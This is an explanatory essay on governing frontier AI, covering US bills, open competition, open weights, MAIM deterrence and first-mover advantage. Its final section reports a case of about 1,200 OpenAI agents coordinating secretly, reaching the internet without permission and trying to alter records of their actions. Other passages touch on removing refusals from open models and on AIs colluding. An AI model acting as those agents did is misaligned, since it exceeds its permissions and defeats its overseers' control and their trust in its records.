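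Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and in November the company called for shared limits. If every developer slows down together, none loses its place. But the companies couldn't easily police such a deal themselves, because they would have no way to punish a member that cheated. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking antitrust law. A government could exempt the companies from that law, or write the limits into law and enforce them itself.

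Lifland supports most of the proposed law but thinks it is far too weak. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States should pause now and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how hard alignment is. A domestic speed limit of a few months would help substantially if companies can solve alignment in a year or two, but very little if it takes ten years.

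### The bills before Congress

A statute would make these promises enforceable. In early December 2026 there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim and colleagues describe as sharing a structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
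|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

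The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's informal approvals into law. Companies would still need permission, but they would know who decides and on what grounds, and could more easily challenge a refusal.

Proposals have become tougher over the year. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill led by the Republican Jay Obernolte. It included audits and incident reports for the largest developers, and uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than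 it already was. Amodei's November outline goes much further than that draft, because it would let the government block training and internal use because of unacceptable risk.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made earlier congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", Duball reports. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

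Any bill that fails to pass by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, to give companies time to prepare. Even if the new Congress passed it at once, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and that could easily happen before then.

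## Open competition among many developers

Some people want many developers to compete, so that no company or government can control AI for everyone else. They would rather nobody had the power to license the training of frontier AI, because a licence requirement keeps out every developer who can't get one.

Most advocates of open competition accept some rules. Adam Thierer, who argued against nationalisation in a June 2026 R Street Institute publication, accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations. He objects to officials deciding which companies deserve support and which kinds of AI they may build.

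### What planners don't know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't run an economy well, because nobody can gather the necessary knowledge in one place. A foreman knows which machine is idle this afternoon, and a shopkeeper knows what customers have stopped asking for. People never write most of this down, and it soon goes out of date. Hayek would leave decisions to "the people who are familiar with these circumstances" (quoted in Acemoglu 2023) and let prices coordinate those decisions. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less without needing to know why.

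Hayek also described competition as a way of discovering things that nobody yet knows, an idea central to the case for decentralisation in the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*. Nobody can be sure which training method, product or safety technique will turn out best. A single project can try only a few of them, while rival companies can try many and copy what works. Thierer points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago. An official choosing which companies to back at that time would probably have missed them.

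The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that people who think a capable AI could do the planner's job confuse different kinds of knowledge. Even an AI that could process every existing record would lack what nobody has recorded and what people would have found out only by competing. Acemoglu worries, in a column that the Khaleej Times reprinted as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, that a market dominated by the leading AI companies may not make much use of local knowledge, because those companies are themselves in the business of centralising information.

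Hayek's argument is strong against a ministry that designs AI products but much weaker against a prohibition. Officials don't need to know what customers want in order to ban training runs above a certain size. Also, trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and prices don't reflect most harm to people who neither buy nor sell the product.

### Rivals as a check on one another

Thierer also argues that officials who control an industry end up protecting the companies in it. In the late 1970s Alfred Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and fares. He decided that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers, and Congress abolished it. Thierer expects AI companies under state control to compete for officials' favour in the same way. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, adds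 that a government with a large stake in today's leading developers would have a reason to protect them from newcomers.

Political control of AI could also become control over what people read. Thierer notes that the Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, and fears that the administration could put similar pressure on an AI company over its models' answers. If there are many models, users can switch to another, and a censor has to pressure several companies instead of one.

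Variety also limits the damage from honest mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

Having several developers build AIs independently also makes it more likely that at least one AI is trustworthy. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50% chance of building a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%. People could then use the good AI to check the others, or side with it in a conflict. But the chance that at least one AI is untrustworthy is also 97%, so this helps only if people can tell which AI to trust and a good AI can stop a bad one. Making the AIs debate each other might help, since AIs of unrelated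 design seem less likely to collude. The benefit is smaller if the developers use similar methods or race each other.

### Whether AI spreads slowly enough

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary institutions will have time to deal with AI. A new AI method can appear suddenly, but companies still have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

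Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help for early warning because the doctor would usually already suspect an infection.

If AI's main economic effects take decades, courts, legislatures and regulators can respond as they did to earlier technologies, and nobody has to decide now who should control superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that concept incoherent as people usually describe it.

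Revenue figures since then can be read in more than one way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Companies of that size have hardly ever grown so fast, but $105 billion is still only about a thousandth of the world's economic output.

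Some uses of AI aren't held back by the time organisations take to change. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede this about attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and it is also true of an AI company that uses a new model for its own research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Leading AI companies* that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of research matters less. That argument is much less reassuring if a company can gain a lot of power from a model it uses only internally.

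### Favouring defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, cares more about which technologies advance than about how fast they do. He calls his approach d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as these don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and more secure computer systems.

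When attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone can offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently. Good defences let people manage without a protector. Buterin therefore criticises enthusiasts who want decentralised AI but neglect defence. He is equally wary of centralising AI to make it safer, because central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He notes, for example, that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic.

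The objection that Buterin found most compelling is that the world can't build all these defences in time if AGI is three years away and superintelligence comes three years later. He would respond with liability rules and, if those were too weak, a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover every chip, so the signatories couldn't stop some developers while letting others continue. The three bodies would still be a central authority, though a far less powerful one than the council in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

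It is also unclear who would pay for the defences. People will buy an air filter for themselves, but few will pay to protect strangers. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments would probably exempt them from any safety rules.

### Giving away the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can change its instructions or train it further, and neither the developer nor a government can take it back. This spreads control over how people use a model, but not over what developers train next. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so outsiders could run these models but not rebuild them.

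Open models are close behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer average lag for cybersecurity than for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds the widest gap on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

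| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
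| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. All these figures also leave out the stronger models that companies haven't released.

The need for chips is less of an obstacle to running a good model than to training one. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Meta's open model, released in October, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Still, the developers in Mozilla's survey named computing and infrastructure costs more often than any other difficulty.

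The supply of open models also depends on companies continuing to release them. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies built seven of those eight, and the Chinese government could tell them to stop publishing weights. The US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

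### Laws and overlapping authorities

Antitrust authorities can stop a leading developer from buying its rivals, or a supplier from cutting off their chips. This matters because AI companies can depend on competitors for computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists Google as one of Anthropic's two main sources. But courts can't remove the high cost of training. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Returns to scale also favor large developers, since a company with more customers can afford a better model, which attracts more customers. Breaking up such a company might leave several that can't afford to train a frontier model.

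Interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together, makes it easy for customers to leave. On OpenRouter, developers can switch models with little effort, and in August the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests there for 51 weeks. But switching becomes harder once an AI agent has years of someone's files and habits to draw on. Common standards also don't guarantee that many companies will share the market. Nicolas (2026) observes in *The moat is moot* that a few huge companies dominate the businesses built on email, text messages and the web, even though all three use open protocols.

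Liability rules don't require officials to approve each model beforehand. Buterin would first hold users liable, because they decide what to do with the AI, and then add the companies that offer and develop it, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do serious damage, which would give them a reason to secure it. If the law also required insurance, competing insurers would judge the risks and charge careless developers more. But big companies can afford premiums and lawyers that small ones can't, so strict liability could reduce the number of developers. Insurers also can't cover the worst disasters, which is partly why the United States has limited the liability of nuclear operators since 1957.

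Authority over AI can also be dispersed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people managed without a private owner or central government. She favoured polycentric governance, in which many independent authorities have overlapping powers. A hospital's AI, for example, might have to satisfy a medical regulator, a state government, a doctors' association and the courts. If a company captured one of them, the others could still object. *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes a similar proposal for professional bodies, universities and open-source communities to govern AI in the fields they know.

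Narayanan and Kapoor want several AI regulators, ideally competing with each other. A national law that overrode state laws would remove many of them. In a later essay, they also admit that this kind of governance is a "tough sell" in the United States, where the government struggles to coordinate its own agencies. AI training is also harder to monitor than fishing in a village, where people can usually see who is taking too many fish, because a state regulator can't see what a company is training in a private data centre.

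### Misuse of public weights

Criminals can download public weights too, and can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that in a test, GLM 5.3, the best open model at cybersecurity, turned fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such fixes become public before users receive the update.

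Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders can use the same tools. For years, programs that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding software flaws, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restricting models helps for at most a few months, until others catch up, so governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. That includes testing the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. To carry out a biological attack, a terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the buyer used AI.

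The Firefox test supports part of this reply. A fix already existed in each case, so delivering updates faster would have protected users without restricting any model. But many hospitals take far longer than browser users to install updates. A delay of a few months can also help a lot if defenders get the best closed models first and use the time to repair their systems. Delay is more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, though only alongside the resilience they want. Biology is harder because the human body can't be updated like software.

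Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend promoting them for now, and want policymakers to be ready to change course. A later ban would stop only new releases, because models already published would stay in circulation.

### Whether the market means a handful of firms

If AI is left to the market, the few companies that can afford to develop it may end up controlling it. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

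Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Their share could grow quickly. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and the two might well run short of chips or money before then.

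Defenders of competition can point out that leaders keep losing their place. ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time in June, while Google's Gemini gained users (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). In July the research firm SemiAnalysis called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and ranked Google fifth, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). Google had leased up to a million chips to Anthropic with no right to take them back. By December, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) presented OpenAI as the company in trouble. The leading pair changed in five months, but both accounts had only two companies in front.

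Open models also limit what the leading developers can charge. Patience argues that they can do this without winning much of the market, because customers won't pay a large premium for a slightly better model. This protects customers from high prices but gives them no say over the next frontier model.

Thierer's best reply is that nationalisation would replace a few companies with one government. This is a good argument against a single national project, but not against regulating the companies or breaking them up, since either would still leave more than one developer. For now, competition gives almost everyone access to AI that was the best in the world three to ten months ago, while a few companies control the newest models. How much their control matters depends on what a company could do with a lead of a few months.

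## A balance of power between rival states

If a lead of a few months could give one country power over all the others, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it from gaining that lead. Some writers think that fear of this outcome could keep the peace without a treaty. They expect that governments won't hand superintelligence to a common body, but that each can make sure nobody else seizes it alone.

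Under a balance of power, each state directs its own AI, up to a limit that its rivals enforce by threats. No institution assigns control, and countries too weak to threaten anyone have no say in where the limit lies.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

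Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals couldn't rely on its promise to use the AI peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. So they would threaten to sabotage the project, and at present they could carry out the threat. Frontier data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

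Sabotage can be mild or severe. A state might begin with spying and with covert operations that spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre or its power supply. Starting with milder measures lets it show its displeasure and its willingness to go further.

Hendrycks and Khoja think some of this will happen whatever anyone recommends, and they want to make it more predictable. They recommend that states tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage and how severe it would be, avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panic, and over time let each other inspect data centres. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, because spies and hackers can start without one.

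The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty also allows sabotage and air strikes as a last resort, but only against a country that breaks limits the members have already agreed on. Hendrycks and Khoja start with the threat of such attacks and expect agreed limits to follow, because governments rarely accept inspectors without a pressing reason.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the original paper as predicting that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. They may well do so, but the original paper's recommendation could still be wrong, because that doesn't guarantee a stable balance afterwards.

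### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence needs red lines that both sides recognise, violations that they can detect, a response that each believes the other would carry out, and weapons that survive long enough to be used. Each of these conditions is hard to meet under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. Companies are likely to move gradually from assisted to fully autonomous research, so the day they cross this line would be harder to identify than a nuclear strike on a city.

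David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that recursion could also be over in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. His essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that the whole scheme assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can spot and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give recursion months to years, and that states could draw the line earlier if necessary. They add that vague lines can work too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a blackout is sudden and obvious, and a vague threat is less useful against something that develops gradually.

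**Detectable violations.** Satellites can find data centres as well as missile silos, but they can't show which algorithms a data centre is running. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that this problem will get worse as developers keep their best models internal for longer. Spies inside the leading project would make violations easier to detect. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its progress, which may lead rivals to assume the worst.

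In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a mistaken intelligence report will do more harm if the government acting on it has promised to attack when it sees recursion.

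In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because this uncertainty makes the period before AGI dangerous. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which governments are likely to abandon first if they expect an attack.

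A threat to sabotage a data centre is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because carrying it out is far less risky. A government that answers a nuclear attack may be inviting its own destruction, though the threat still works because even a small chance of losing every major city is frightening. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state disrupts a rival's project because the project alarms it, without waiting to be attacked. The threat can deter even if nobody can prove afterwards who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

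Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, raised a harder objection in a March 2025 commentary. They pointed out that a country whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would lose by giving the project up voluntarily, so it might as well try. If a project costs 10, success is worth 200 and sabotage works 90% of the time, the country can still expect 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from racing, compared with 0 from stopping. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make racing worse than stopping.

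Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined country might race anyway. Sabotage would still slow the country down and force it to spend money on defences, and the country would reveal how belligerent it was by pressing on. Rivals could then consider stronger measures. Punishment beyond the loss of the project would improve deterrence, but it would also bring the two sides closer to the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

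In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that governments have the foresight to take such drastic steps. They also question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare attacks on it, so they need little foresight. They add that recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one.

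MAIM is stable only while neither side can protect its AI projects, whereas nuclear deterrence is stable because each side can protect its weapons, for example by putting them on submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Better AI may by itself make projects this resistant, since it can find and fix the weaknesses that saboteurs use.

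It is also hard for a country to stay vulnerable to sabotage while protecting its model weights from theft, because many defences against spies also keep out saboteurs. If it secures its weights properly, its rivals could think it was preparing to break out. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, adds that deliberately leaving American AI exposed would be difficult in practice because it is spread over many sites owned by private companies.

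Hendrycks and Khoja find the nuclear comparison unhelpful as a test of MAIM. Mutual assured destruction has lasted even though events have often strained its assumptions, and MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a system with proper verification. That is easier than lasting forever, but still hard, because AI is likely to change fastest during those years.

### Why a declining state may attack first

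In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational states go to war. War harms both sides, so both should prefer a deal that reflects who would probably win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Weakville can hand over 80% of the spoils, and both will avoid the losses of fighting.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why such deals fail. The first is that states hide their real strength and resolve, so they may disagree about who would win. The second is that even if they agree on everything, they can't trust each other to keep a deal that nobody can enforce. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it is worst when one side is about to become much stronger.

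Two hypothetical states dispute something that provides benefits worth 10 this year. Seen from today, each later year's benefits are worth 10% less than the previous year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 100. If the states fight now, the declining state has a 60% chance of winning and the rising state has a 40% chance. The winner takes everything, and each state loses 15 by fighting.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 60 − 15 = 45. Suppose instead that it waits, and its chance of winning drops to 20% next year. The rising state can give it at most the whole 10 this year. From next year, a war would be worth only 20 − 15 = 5 to the declining state, so the rising state can offer it exactly 5 and keep the rest. That offer is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 to the declining state, less than the 45 it can expect from attacking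 now.

Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth 50 to each, to war now, which is worth 45 to one and 40 − 15 = 25 to the other. The rising state would happily promise the split today, but the declining state knows that next year its rival will have an 80% chance of winning and can demand far more.

The decision depends on the size of the shift and the cost of war:

| Declining state's chance next year (rising state's) | Cost of war to the declining state | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Better choice |
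|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (45%) | 15 | 45 | 46 | Wait |
| 50% (50%) | 15 | 45 | 41.5 | Attack |
| 20% (80%) | 15 | 45 | 14.5 | Attack |
| 20% (80%) | 60 | 0 | 10 | Wait |

If the declining state's chance falls to 20%, it does better by attacking whenever its losses from fighting would be less than 50, half of everything in dispute.

Fearon's general condition for an attack is δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>. p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the value today of a benefit that arrives in a year, and c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the disputed benefits. In the second row of the table, 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05, which is more than 1.5 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.015, so the declining state attacks. The formula holds as long as war next year would still be worth something to the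 declining state. In the last row it wouldn't be, so the values have to be compared directly.

In this model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise otherwise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war.

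Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to a common cause, "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power". If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival content with a concession each year. Russia's army grew over years, but an intelligence explosion might shift power within months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* adds that treaties usually hold because other countries would punish whoever broke them, but nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

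Seen this way, MAIM offers a substitute for war. If a government can prevent the shift in power by wrecking a training run, it doesn't need to bomb anyone. But a less drastic attack is also more tempting, so the balance could involve a great deal of sabotage, and a nuclear power may retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

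### Ways to make a promise believable

A rising state can reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. MacAskill's draft treaty for AI similarly offers outsiders profits and access to models. His kill switches and Bostrom's shared off switch go further, because they would let other countries stop the AI without attacking anyone.

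*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that reliable lie detectors could show whether leaders meant to keep their word, or that the AI could refuse to help its country subdue others. But foreign governments would need a way to check the AI's instructions and assurance that nobody would retrain it afterward.

Work published in 2026 puts more weight on reassurance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that what matters is how threatening American AI looks to US adversaries, even if the capability they fear turns out to be impossible. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it wouldn't use AI to threaten other states. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war.

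Mueller observes that a state can discourage an attack by protecting its AI, by threatening retaliation or by making peace more attractive. It can't get the most out of all three at once, because a well-protected country can't also reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. He finds that a few measures have little downside, including better methods of tracing cyberattacks and spare capacity that lets a project recover. He would also like governments to stop overselling AGI as a weapon, though AI companies have a strong incentive to oversell it to investors.

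*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds on this. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster whatever course the race takes. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. It is almost the reverse of MAIM, since rivals can't easily sabotage a resilient industry.

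In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that rivals may have reason to cooperate once the model includes risks they share, such as misaligned AI. If both sides would suffer from an accident, winning is worth less to each. The results of such models depend on the payoffs their makers choose, and governments disagree about how large the shared risks are.

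### Whether nuclear weapons already keep the balance

Fearon doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear states nearly as much as MAIM's supporters fear. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country can't safely invade an opponent that could destroy several of its cities, however good the invader's drones or large its economy. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

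To escape nuclear retaliation, an AGI-enabled state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every one the rival used. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its submarines to a lake such as Baikal or Superior. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into a city. Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken today's defences and set off a costly arms race to restore them.

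In the terms of the worked example, Fearon thinks the shift is smaller than people expect and the cost of war is closer to 60 than to 15. Rivals would then have little reason to attack an AI project, and much less reason to race. He may be underrating superintelligence, whose abilities are hard to bound in advance. He answers that if one assumes godlike abilities, racing makes no sense either, because nobody could hold even their own government to account once it had them.

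Leaders may not share this view. Mueller stresses that their beliefs about AGI will decide whether they attack, and a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still strike. A government might also hold back because sabotage would destroy AI it hopes to copy. China, for example, could let the Americans spend the money, then copy the results and put them to use faster.

Nuclear weapons also protect only the states that have them, and only their most vital interests. They would give India little say in how an American superintelligence treats Indian workers, and they would do nothing for Brazil, which has none.

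### More and less centralised development

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a July 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) outlines three of them.

| Scenario | How AGI develops | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| "Cold War 2" | Decentralised | America's rivals, especially China |
| "The New '90s" | Centralised | The United States, with others trailing behind |
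| "The Corked Bottle" | The world halts development after a large AI malfunction | Nobody gets AGI for the time being |

"Cold War 2" is closest to a balance of power. Several actors have AGI, so no state can dictate to the rest, but they live with the same suspicion and risk of war as in the first Cold War. "The New '90s" recalls the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, rivals would try to sabotage a project leading to such a world before it succeeded. In 1991 the Soviet Union's rivals didn't have to stop it from building anything, and the United States became dominant without a war between the two. An AI project that openly aimed at dominance would give its rivals much more warning than the Soviet collapse did.

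"The Corked Bottle" describes a halt like the one MAIM is meant to achieve, but this one follows an accident. Fear of the technology might unite governments better than fear of each other, since such an accident threatens all of them and leaves no winner for the others to resent.

The scenarios illustrate possibilities and don't show how likely each one is. Centralisation needn't favour the United States, for instance, because a single Chinese project could pull ahead. A balance between states also doesn't determine who controls AI inside each of them. Two governments could restrain each other for decades while each used its own AI to dominate its citizens.

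## Whether the first developer gains a decisive lead

If the first developer of transformative AI can dominate everyone else, leaving control to competition means that whoever wins the race rules. If rivals catch up before the leader can do much with its advantage, there is less power to allocate, and a joint monopoly might concentrate more of it than the race would have. Supporters of a joint project, a ban or mutual sabotage all take the possibility of domination seriously, while most defenders of open competition expect rivals to catch up in time.

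### The world-government argument

Forethought's January 2026 research note on AGI and world government argues from four premises that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having set one up.

1. The project decides whom its AI obeys.
2. AI research by AI compounds, so AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the whole world.
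4. Nobody stops the project in time.

Forethought gives what it calls speculative examples of what such a project might do, such as automating at least 99% of the economy, disarming every other military power without bloodshed and taking sole control of resources in space. It also lists a much less dramatic possibility, in which AI progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt without difficulty.

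Small differences in confidence about each premise compound. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all four are true. At 50% each, that chance falls to 6%.

### Whom the AI obeys

The argument assumes that the project has solved alignment. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that developers haven't solved it yet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A developer whose superintelligence behaved like this would not control it, even if the developer was ahead of its competitors.

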